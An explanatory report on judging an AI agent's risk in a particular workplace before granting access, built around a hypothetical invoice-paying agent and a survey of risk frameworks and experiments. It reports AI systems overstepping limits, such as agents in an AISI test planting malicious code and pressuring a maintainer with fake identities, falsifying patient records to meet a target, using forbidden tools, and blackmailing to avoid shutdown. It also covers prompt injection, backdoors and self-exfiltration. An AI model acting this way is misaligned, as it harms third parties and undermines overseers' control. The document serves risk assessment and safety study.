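# Whether an AI agent's risk in a particular workplace can be assessed before it is given real tools and authority

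## What does it mean to assess an agent in its setting before it has access?

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it take actions over many steps. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, manage files and handle money. Assessing an agent before it has real access to anything means judging how likely it is to do harm in the workplace where it will be used, and how bad that harm could be. An organisation needs this judgement to decide whether to switch the agent on, what to let it do alone and which checks to apply. The judgement is hard because the risk comes partly from the model, which researchers can test in advance, and partly from a workplace the agent has not yet entered.

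*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads the amount and vendor from each photo, picks an expense category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may recognize that it does not know the cap and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The freedom to choose steps that nobody scripted is most of what makes an agent useful, but it also means that an assessor cannot review a list of everything the agent will do.

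Mistakes also do more harm. A mistake in a conversation usually stays text, but in live software the same mistake can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer of money, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*.

A hypothetical firm pays 40 invoices every working day, averaging $2,000 each, for a daily total of about $80,000. The firm plans to give this work to an agent, which will read the email inbox where invoices arrive, look up suppliers in the firm's records and release payments below $10,000 without anyone's approval. The money will come from an account that holds $3 million. The agent does not have access to any of these systems yet, and the firm wants to know what risks it would take on by granting it.

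### Tools, affordances, permissions and authority

A tool is software that the agent can operate, such as an email program or a bank's payment page. Tools give the agent affordances, which are the actions its surroundings make technically possible. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, class affordances, permissions and the deployment context (what the agent is used for and the environment around it) as "extrinsic" factors in risk. Their "intrinsic" factors are the model's capabilities, or what it can do when it tries, and its propensities, or what it tends to do in a given situation.

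An agent's affordances can differ from its permissions. The bank's payment page may be able to send $50,000 to any account in the world, and perhaps to change a supplier's stored bank details. The firm permits only payments below $10,000. If the bank's software enforces that limit, a larger payment fails whatever the agent does. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, a larger payment remains possible and the firm is relying on the model to obey. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. They add that the size of an action is a poor guide to its consequences, since a single click can confirm a destructive operation.

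An agent's authority is the set of decisions and actions it may carry out without a person approving each one. In Anthropic's own products, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The invoice agent could send a payment itself under "always allow", but under "needs approval" it could only prepare the payment for a person to approve. The firm in the example intends to use "always allow" for all payments below $10,000. Its invoices average $2,000, so this is likely to cover most of them.

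*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, in which authority, responsibility and accountability pass from one party to another within clear roles and boundaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that an AI cannot be sanctioned and cannot answer for what it does, so accountability does not pass to it as it would to an employee. If the agent pays a fraudster, someone at the firm will have to explain the payment.

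### The model, the agent system and the deployment

"Testing the AI" may mean testing the model, the agent system or the deployment. The model is what the developer, the company that trained it, releases. The agent system is the model with its instructions and tools. The deployment is that system at work inside a particular organisation, the deployer, with its data, staff, suppliers and ways of catching errors. Anthropic divides an agent into four components that fit this scheme fairly well. The model, the tools and the "harness" (the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates) make up the agent system. The fourth component, the environment, covers where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach, and it belongs to the deployment. The deployment also includes the people who check payments and the procedure for a payment that has gone wrong.

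Suppose the developer reports that its model almost never approved a fraudulent invoice in tests. This is good news for the invoice firm, but for several reasons it isn't enough to show that deployment would be safe.

The same action can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Under *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act under risk, an action's safety depends on whom it affects, its consequences and whether anyone can still intervene. Paying a supplier at a new bank account is routine if a colleague has phoned the supplier to confirm the change, but without that call the payment may be the final step of a fraud. A model cannot tell the two cases apart unless its setting provides a way to do so, such as a record of the call.

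The finished system can also have risks that no test of the model measured. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) gives unauthorised transactions and incomplete workflows as examples, and argues that how far evidence about a model applies to a product depends on the product's instructions, tools, access controls, users and consequences. This position paper draws on practitioners' experience and twelve kinds of use, from clinical documentation to shopping, but reports no experiment. Its argument is still persuasive for the invoice agent, because a test in which the model labels invoices as genuine or false cannot reveal that the payment tool sends the money twice when a connection drops.

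The setting also includes the instructions the firm gives the agent. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in smaller firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision which a firm "probably has not consciously made". Its explanation is that evaluations specify the task precisely, while a busy firm describes the job in a sentence. A developer's test might tell the model to match each invoice to a purchase order, compare the bank details with the last payment and stop if either check fails, where the firm might just write "pay the invoices that come in". The study's data come from deployments with few resources, so the effect might be smaller at a bank with a department for configuring agents. The invented firm, which handles 40 invoices a day, seems closer to the firms in the study.

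A model's failures in testing are more likely to carry over to the workplace than its successes. If a model follows instructions that a tester has hidden in an email (an attack known as prompt injection), the firm has reason to worry about any inbox that strangers can write to. If the model resists, the firm has learned only that it resists those emails with that arrangement of tools. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to stress the quality of its training, accepts that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can leave a well-trained model open to exploitation.

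### Attempt, success and harm

A common way to make the question tractable is to split the risk into factors:

> expected harm = chance that the agent attempts a harmful action × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm if it does

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, is based on the first two of these. The model can cause harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. Anthropic therefore assesses alignment (how likely the model is to make such an attempt) separately from monitoring and security (how likely an attempt is to get past the company's defences).

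The idea predates AI agents. A guide to assessing information security risks from NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar split (SP 800-30). FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains it with the example of an attempt to knock a website offline. The analyst estimates how likely attacks are, then how likely an attack is to cause downtime, and judges the size of the damage separately.

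To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the firm pays 10,000 invoices a year and the agent attempts a wrong payment once in every 2,000. The firm's checks stop four out of five of these attempts, and each wrong payment that gets through costs $6,000. On average, the agent makes five attempts a year and one succeeds, for an expected annual loss of $6,000. A one-in-500 chance each year of losing the whole $3 million has the same expected loss. Few owners would regard the two risks as equal, so an assessor has to run the calculation separately for each kind of harmful action and not overlook the rare, ruinous ones.

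For a deployer, an "attempt" is any action that would do harm if it went through. Anthropic's update leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people because it concerns models that act against their developer's intentions. The invoice firm has to count these too, since it loses the same amount from a payment to the wrong account whether the agent misread a digit, obeyed a hidden instruction or diverted the money for its own purposes.

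None of the three factors belongs to the model alone:

| Factor | What the model contributes | What the setting contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | How often it errs, how easily hidden instructions sway it, whether it tends to work around obstacles | The wording of its instructions, the number of fraudulent emails, how difficult the task is |
| Chance of success | Its skill at getting past a check or covering its tracks | Limits that the bank enforces, people who review payments |
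| Harm after success | Relatively little: mainly which harmful action it takes | The account balance, the time before anyone notices, whether the bank can recall the money |

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, illustrates the first two factors. In July 2026 its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The model clearly affected whether an attempt occurred. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two across 35 runs, and the other five models took none. The setting mattered too. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in a number of runs a faulty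 prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so an assessor who counted only harm would have recorded nothing. But AISI judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

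Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 divides risk slightly differently from the formula, into the probability of an occurrence, the expected harm if it occurs and the fraction of that harm that defences fail to prevent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, fine "if you could measure these things". The criticism is fair, because multiplying the factors adds no knowledge. The multiplication is still useful because the assessor has to state which factor each piece of evidence is about.

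The factors can also be correlated. Anthropic's April update notes that some of the rare contexts in which a model misbehaves might also be good opportunities to do damage, though it expects this overlap to be rare. If the invoice agent's wrong payments cluster on days when the reviewer is on holiday, the checks will stop fewer than four in five of them, and an estimate based on yearly averages will be too low.

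### Why not simply try it?

Every factor depends on the setting, so the most informative test would take place there, but testing there is dangerous. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) that if an unreleased model acts on live systems, the harms the test is meant to forecast, such as a leak of sensitive information, can happen during the test. The alternative is to rebuild the files, databases and services that the agent's actions depend on and change. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an exact reconstruction may be infeasible.

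If the invoice firm runs a live trial, the agent uses the real inbox and the real account, so any wrong payment is real. It is safer to test the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching real systems, with a pretend bank and pretend suppliers. But the pretend suppliers will not send three versions of the same invoice or phone to complain unless someone thinks to add this, and no real fraudster will be studying the firm's habits. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

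AISI gave the agents internet access to measure what they could really do, and the test reached real people. Yet AISI cannot say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. So even this live trial, which carried real danger, did not settle how the same models would behave in ordinary work.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, ordinary risk management involves listing every activity of a new system and assessing each one before launch, a procedure that does not suit agents with a broad remit. Many of these agents never leave the experimental phase because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Others are approved after the organisation restricts them to procedural tasks. The paper suggests either approving the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or treating the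 agent more like an apprentice and building up evidence of its fitness over time. The apprentice approach requires some access from the start, so the organisation still has to decide what access to give the agent on its first day.

An organisation deciding whether to give an agent access can draw on four kinds of evidence. It can trace on paper what each planned tool and permission would let the agent do. Researchers can run experiments that change one feature of an artificial workplace, such as the wording of the instructions, and compare what the agent does. Developers and deployers can simulate the deployment with records of past work or imitation tools. The organisation can also draw on experience with earlier models in similar jobs, which Anthropic used as part of its case for Mythos Preview.

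## What can be worked out on paper from the access an agent will have?

An organisation can learn a good deal about an agent's risk before running it, because the accounts, tools and limits the agent will have are facts about the organisation's own systems that someone can look up. These facts can be used to identify which harmful actions the planned access would allow and how much damage they could do before somebody stepped in, but not to predict what the agent will do.

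### Recording the setting

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, separates facts that affect how bad a failure would be from facts that affect how likely it is. Those affecting severity include how much error the line of work can tolerate, how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its changes. Those affecting likelihood include how freely the agent chooses its own steps and how complex the task is. Access to outside systems affects both, because data can leak and attackers can get in through those connections.

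The invoice firm could record the following before its agent runs:

| Variable | How to establish it | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use and stakes | Ask the people who do the job now what an error costs | Pays about $80,000 a day to suppliers |
| Systems and data within reach | Log in with the agent's own credentials and list everything they open | Inbox, supplier records, the bank's payment page |
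| Permissions | Read the settings in each system, then try to exceed them | Payments below $10,000 without approval |
| Exposure to text written by outsiders | Trace each input back to whoever can write it | Anyone in the world can email the inbox |
| Reversibility of actions | Ask the bank when and how it can recall a payment | Uncertain for payments, impossible for leaked data |
| Speed and volume | Find the limits that software imposes, ignoring how fast people work | No limit on the number of payments |
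| Connections to other systems | Follow each output to the systems and people that act on it | Accounting records, suppliers' own systems |
| Review | Name the reviewer, what that person sees and the longest gap between reviews | Daily or every five working days, still to be decided |

Most of these entries require no knowledge of AI, but some are easy to get wrong. To assess exposure to outsiders, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route by which untrusted data can move through a system. The firm's inbox is an obvious route, but untrusted text can also reach the agent through the supplier records if staff paste in notes from suppliers' emails. That route is easy to miss because the records look like safe internal data.

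Speed should have its own entry because a person's working pace limits what they can do without anyone having to write that limit down. A clerk who pays 40 invoices a day would need more than a week to send 300 payments, while an agent that took ten seconds per payment could send them in 50 minutes.

Whether an action can be undone depends on its consequences as well as on the action itself. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request before letting an agent handle them. It considered how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%,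 which include security changes. The scheme seems sensible, but Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it again but cannot undo the exposure of whatever the impostor has read.

Several organisations publish forms for collecting such facts. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* consists of seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has its own narrowly scoped credentials. Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* has fields for the reversibility of each decision, outside recipients of data, rollback procedures and actions that need approval, such as financial transactions above $10,000. The invoice firm could complete either form honestly and still not know how much it might lose, because neither has a field for the total the agent could spend.

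Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a machine-readable record of an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs, modelled on the component lists that accompany some software. A reviewer can mark any field as unknown. They completed the record for 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. A program can compare two versions of the record and flag an agent that has gained a tool or lost an approval step since the last review.

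### From a record to a judgement

Stix and colleagues designed their framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions to address loss of control, a much larger danger than a wrong payment. They use the term for cases in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system and the damage is large enough to count as a national-level event. They set capabilities and propensities aside because researchers disagree about which of them a system would need to cause such an event, which smaller skills make up each capability, and at what level any of them becomes dangerous. There is also no agreed way to account for several capabilities in combination. Stix and colleagues accept that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but officials who have to act now can inspect a system's access without settling these disputes.

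The invoice firm likewise has no good way to measure the model's propensities, but it can ask its bank about payment limits. The drawback of this approach is that two agents with the same access receive the same assessment, even if one is far more reliable.

The framework starts with the deployment context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and would be likely to spread before people could respond, because of complexity or lack of time. A military could use an agent to transcribe old documents for an archive or to operate a targeting system, but only the second use is high-stakes. Whether or not the context is high-stakes, the assessor then looks for failures that could cascade through connected systems. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

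Next, the assessor considers whether the task needs each affordance, lists every action it would enable and the possible consequences, and then restricts it as far as is feasible. Listing every action is demanding because the bank's payment page, which the firm wants for a single purpose, may also let a user schedule future payments, raise a limit or download years of statements.

The last step is to cut permissions to the minimum the task requires, weighing the benefits of letting the agent act alone against the loss of oversight. Stix and colleagues also want assessors to consider that future systems could manipulate poorly informed staff into granting them more affordances or permissions. The organisation should repeat the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

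*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives a more detailed way to list what could go wrong. Its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework uses "capabilities" to mean the actions an agent can carry out with its tools, such as running code or making business transactions. This is closer to affordances and permissions than to the model's skills. Each risk in an ARC register has a source (a component, the system's design or one of these actions), a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. An agent that pays invoices, for example, might misread an account number or obey a fraudster's email, or its payment tool might send the money twice.

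The assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then sets aside those below the organisation's thresholds. In two hypothetical examples, a research assistant starts with 38 risks and ends with 10, which require 17 controls, while an app-building agent starts with 48 and ends with 25, partly because its company has chosen a lower threshold. Filtering keeps the work manageable, but it can remove rare, ruinous risks. The research assistant's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If a risk has to reach both, a small chance of losing the invoice firm's whole $3 million, scored 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, would be set aside. Scoring likelihood also requires forecasting the agent's behaviour, which Stix and colleagues were trying to avoid.

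Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, concentrate on writing down the boundary of an agent's authority and checking that something enforces it. Their Agent Operating Envelope specifies:

- permitted and prohibited actions, and any approvals they need
- the accounts, data, tools and counterparties involved
- limits on operations, resources and duration
- when the agent must refer a matter to a person, and how the organisation can revoke its authority

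The assessor has to judge the envelope as a whole, including sequences of actions and total exposure. A separate scale from 0 to 4 summarises how independently the agent may act. At level 2 it needs approval for each consequential action, and at level 3 it can take a defined class of them without approval. The invoice agent would be at level 3 for payments below $10,000. The level does not measure risk, since two agents at level 3 could have spending limits of $100 and $1 million.

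Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a payment assistant at a fictional bank. They rate each safeguard as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The bank's existing payment service is rated sufficient, but its integration with the assistant is rated not yet demonstrated. Before release, tests must show that the system rejects a payment if the payee was changed after the customer approved it, and that a timeout does not lead to a second payment. The bank therefore authorises engineering and evaluation but not deployment.

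Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their method empirically, and Khoo and colleagues leave validation of their risks and controls to future work. The operating envelope is still the most useful of these tools for the invoice firm, because it requires the figures the firm needs to calculate a maximum loss.

### Hazard analysis

Harm can also come from the way permissions interact, which is easy to miss when reviewing them one at a time. Safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. The analyst looks for parts that might break and also for ways that parts working correctly could together cause a loss.

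*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though no tool has malfunctioned and there is no attacker.

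The analysis starts with the people affected and ends with a rule that software can enforce. The table shows the main steps for the calendar agent and the same steps applied to the invoice agent.

| Step | Calendar agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify who has a stake | The user and the other attendees | The firm and its suppliers |
| Ask what they value | Privacy for the user, prompt notice for attendees | Money that reaches the right account |
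| Turn each value into a loss | Private information leaks, or attendees learn of a change too late | A fraudster receives a supplier's money |
| Find behaviour that could cause the loss | Including private details in an email | Accepting new bank details from an email and then paying |
| Write a requirement | Emails contain only essential details unless the user agrees to more | No payment to a new account until staff have phoned the supplier |
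| Make it an enforceable rule | Block any email containing information that is private from its recipient | The bank pays only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit |

Under the proposal, software separate from the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without confirmation and refer ambiguous ones to the user. Doshi and colleagues described the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for building formal models, and searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

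This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and sufficient for the modelled agent, but weaker evidence about a real calendar, because the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules, and a privacy rule works only if the data is labelled correctly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same method beyond small office tasks, to the risk that a research agent inside an AI company might smuggle out the company's code.

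### The most the invoice agent could lose

If the firm can rely on its limits, it can calculate a worst case without estimating how the agent will behave. It simply assumes that the agent attempts the most damaging payments its access allows and that all of them succeed. What remains to be worked out is how much money can leave before a person notices and stops the agent:

> largest loss through payments = the smaller of (money the account can supply) and (daily limit × paying days between reviews)

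The firm's plan limits each payment but not the daily total. The per-payment limit barely reduces the worst case, since 300 payments of $9,999 come to $2,999,700. A daily limit would reduce it much more, provided that someone reviews the payments.

| Daily limit | Review of payments | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Daily or less often | $3 million |
| $100,000 | Every working day | $100,000 |
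| $100,000 | Every five working days | $500,000 |

These figures assume that the bank enforces the daily limit but recovers nothing, that payments leave only on working days, that the account has no overdraft or automatic top-up, and that the reviewer catches every wrong payment at each review and stops the agent. If the account can also pay at weekends, a gap of five working days contains seven paying days and the exposure rises to $700,000. If the reviewer takes two weeks off and nobody fills in, the exposure is $1 million even without weekend payments. If the reviews take place but nobody recognises the fraud, the agent could send the full $3 million in 30 working days.

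The firm normally pays about $80,000 a day, so it cannot set the limit much below $100,000 without delaying genuine invoices. It is easier to review more often. Reviewing daily instead of every five working days reduces the worst case by $400,000 without restricting the agent's work.

This bound is the same whether the model is careless, deceived or deliberately stealing, and it does not change when the developer releases a new version. It is far above the expected loss of $6,000 a year in the earlier example. The firm needs both figures because the bound does not measure how likely a $100,000 loss is, and the expected loss depends on guesses about the agent's behaviour that could be badly wrong.

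The bound also covers only money that leaves through the bank. The agent can read the inbox and the supplier records, which may contain bank details, negotiated prices and personal information. If it can also send email, it could disclose the entire supplier list in one message. That disclosure could not be reversed, and a daily limit would do little to prevent it. The agent could also agree to a contract by email, corrupt the accounting records that reviewers rely on, or fail to pay a supplier whose deliveries the firm needs. Each kind of loss needs its own limit. To limit leaks, the firm might let the agent open only one supplier's record at a time and send email only to addresses that staff have approved.

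The supplier list can leak only because the agent has permission both to read the records and to send messages. Doshi and colleagues cite a similar case on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code, in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents.

Payments have the same weakness. Suppose an agent can pay suppliers and correct the firm's supplier records, and the bank pays only the accounts in those records. Correcting a record moves no money, and paying a recorded supplier does not normally send money to a stranger. But the agent can replace a supplier's account number with a fraudster's and then pay it. The payment passes every automatic check because it is below $10,000 and the account is in the records.

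The two permissions can belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread across several of a company's agents could combine, so that the company can find the arrangements that need redesign or an extra approval step. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 30 make 435, not counting chains of three.

### When analysis on paper is not enough

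The worst-case figures are reliable only if the limits behind them are enforced, and an instruction to the agent does not enforce a limit. IMDA advises organisations to block access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it, and to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. The invoice firm can run this check before the agent exists. A member of staff logs in with the credentials the agent will have and tries to send $10,000 to another of the firm's own accounts, exceed the daily limit and add a new payee. If any of these attempts succeeds, the firm has to recalculate its worst-case figure.

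The inventory of access also has to be complete, and a list of tools can leave out much of what an agent can reach. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes "ambient authority", the power an agent inherits from the environment it runs in, such as stored passwords and network connections. An agent may also be able to start an automated process that has more access than the agent itself. Goel tested an agent based on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, in several artificial scenarios. In one, the agent accessed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs without safeguards. These runs don't show how often this happens at work, but a reviewer who had recorded only the agent's tools would have missed a real route to the secrets.

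A program that compares records of an agent's access can detect only changes that appear in those records. Dutta and Moharir tested theirs by making 33 changes to the recorded access of their 13 agents, and it correctly identified every one. But if someone leaves a password on the server and does not declare it, the old and new records will be identical.

Agents from outside suppliers are even harder to inventory, because the buyer may not be able to see how they work or what they connect to. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD, by default, confines agents built into suppliers' products to those products. The company can check this limit even though it cannot complete an inventory.

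Some jobs require such broad access that even a perfect inventory has limited use. The invoice agent is a fairly easy case because its job is narrow and its main danger can be measured in dollars. An agent that operates a computer through the screen and browser can do almost anything a person could do there, so listing every possible action is hopeless. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to narrow agents because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions make a system less useful, and they expect growing economic and strategic pressure to grant wider access. They also think future systems may find ways around the restrictions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, where analysis on paper works best, but some companies already use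 agents for much more.

When Anthropic published its risk update in April 2026, its staff were using Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, in work that included research and model training. Anthropic considered six pathways to serious harm, including the model hiding backdoors (secret ways into software) in the company's code, poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company. It left out pathways that depended on external use because only a small group of outside customers could use the model. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the six pathways. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out any of the six based on the model's limited access alone. It also needed evidence about how the model behaved and whether the company's monitoring and security would stop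 a harmful attempt.

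## Which features of a workplace change what an agent does?

An agent's access limits the harm it can do, but how often it attempts something harmful can change with the setting. Before its agent starts work, the invoice firm chooses, for example, whether to set a daily target, what to name the tools, and whether to tell the agent to use its own judgement or to ask. To find out which choices matter, researchers keep the model and task the same, change one feature of an artificial workplace, run the agent many times under each version, and compare how often it breaks a rule. If nothing else differs, a gap too large to be chance must come from the feature they changed.

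### Goals, threats and supervision

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large experiment of this kind, run at AISI. It used 11 simulated workplaces, each with an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that violate norms or the intentions of the people in charge. In one, the model decides which messages the chief executive needs to see, and could suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, an employee asks the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the model could fail to send it.

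The team varied 12 features of these workplaces. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goal. These were whether the model has a stated goal, whether people's goals conflict with the model's, whether someone plans to replace or restrict it, whether people will review its actions, whether the unsanctioned action would work, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six included instructions to avoid misconduct, instructions to act independently or consult people, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. Software set each feature at random for each run, so runs that differed in one feature were on average alike in the others. The team collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

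They measured effects in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Their statistical model is a sum:

> log odds of an unsanctioned action = baseline for that model and workplace + effect of feature 1 + … + effect of feature 12

Each effect in the sum multiplies the odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%. The scale suits rare behaviour because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

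According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a plain account of the same study, a stated goal and a conflict of goals each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5. If a stated goal raised the invoice agent's rate of wrong payments by that factor, from one in 2,000 to about one in 1,333, the expected loss in the earlier example would rise from $6,000 to $9,000 a year. Removing the firm's checks would raise the loss more, to $30,000 a year.

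Four features that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by about five, if their effects combine as the formula assumes. The formula has no term for interactions, so it can't represent a target that matters only when the agent also has a reason to hide a failure.

The effects of a stated goal and a conflict of goals were also fairly consistent. Of the significant effects Järviniemi and colleagues found for these two features in particular models and workplaces, 92% went in the expected direction. Instructions had large effects too. Models misbehaved less when told not to do things people would disapprove of, and they responded to instructions about whether to act independently or consult someone.

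Human review and the chance that the unsanctioned action would succeed had weaker and less consistent effects. This is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating whether they would succeed or be caught. But the models may have missed the cues about success, which were often subtle, while threats and conflicts could take up several paragraphs. Telling the invoice agent that someone will review its payments may therefore do little to improve its conduct. Review is still worth having because the reviewer can catch wrong payments.

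Much of the interest in threats comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The AISI team built on this work and also found that threats and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour, though threats did so less consistently.

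Neither finding is certain to hold for current models. The newest models in the AISI experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' follow-up to the 2025 experiments, mostly presents new scenarios instead of repeating the old comparisons. It notes that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour, so training can weaken a model's response to a threat even if the workplace stays the same.

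### Pressure and performance targets

A busy firm may well set its agent a deadline, though it is unlikely to threaten the agent with replacement. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of pressure in 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the spread of AI systems. In each scenario, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool, either of which could complete its task. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that it did not cause the fault. It can keep trying the safe tool, give up or use the harmful one.

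The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing urgency from increasingly senior people. Depending on the version, the messages concern time, money, scarce resources, the agent's own survival, an offer of more power, or weaker supervision. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without these messages and 46.9% with them. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

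These figures exaggerate the effect of pressure. The agent had only one round to fail without pressure and up to 13 with it, and a single use of the forbidden tool in any round counted as a failure. An agent that was unaffected by the messages and had a 5% chance of failing in each round would still fail in about 49% of scenarios over 13 rounds. A fairer test would send another group of agents the same number of neutral reminders. Pressure probably has some effect, since many models cited it when they justified using the forbidden tool, but its size is unclear. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

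*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studies performance targets and has results for 2026 models. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has a target of 50 invitations a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result just above the cut-off, and the agent can edit their records. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided that these results were probably data entry errors and overwrote all 25.

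Across the benchmark, the 12 models committed serious violations in 0.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20) of runs, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. Every scenario has a target, so these rates can't show whether targets cause misconduct. The benchmark does vary the wording. In one version the user insists that the agent must reach the target, while in the other the user only describes what depends on it.

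The wording made a modest difference on average. Across 473 completed pairs of runs, the models committed violations in 34% of runs with the insistent wording and 29% of runs with the softer wording. The difference was larger for some models. When the wording changed from softer to insistent, the violation rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 27.5% to 45.0%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. With only 40 runs per model with each wording, some of these differences may be due to chance. The invoice firm can't assume that softening "clear every invoice today" to "we aim to clear every invoice today" will prevent violations.

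Both studies also found that models usually recognise the rule they are breaking. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the forbidden tools were allowed, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time. In the targets study, seven of the 11 models that committed violations later judged at least 82% of their own violations unethical. The invoice firm would therefore learn little from asking its agent whether it would ever pay an unverified account.

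### Instructions and available tools

Small changes to text can have larger effects than the average result for targets suggests. Sehwag and colleagues repeated their experiment after giving the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names. The tools did the same things, and the instructions still forbade them by name with the same warning about the consequences. The average rate at which models used the forbidden tools rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. It rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini but barely changed for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

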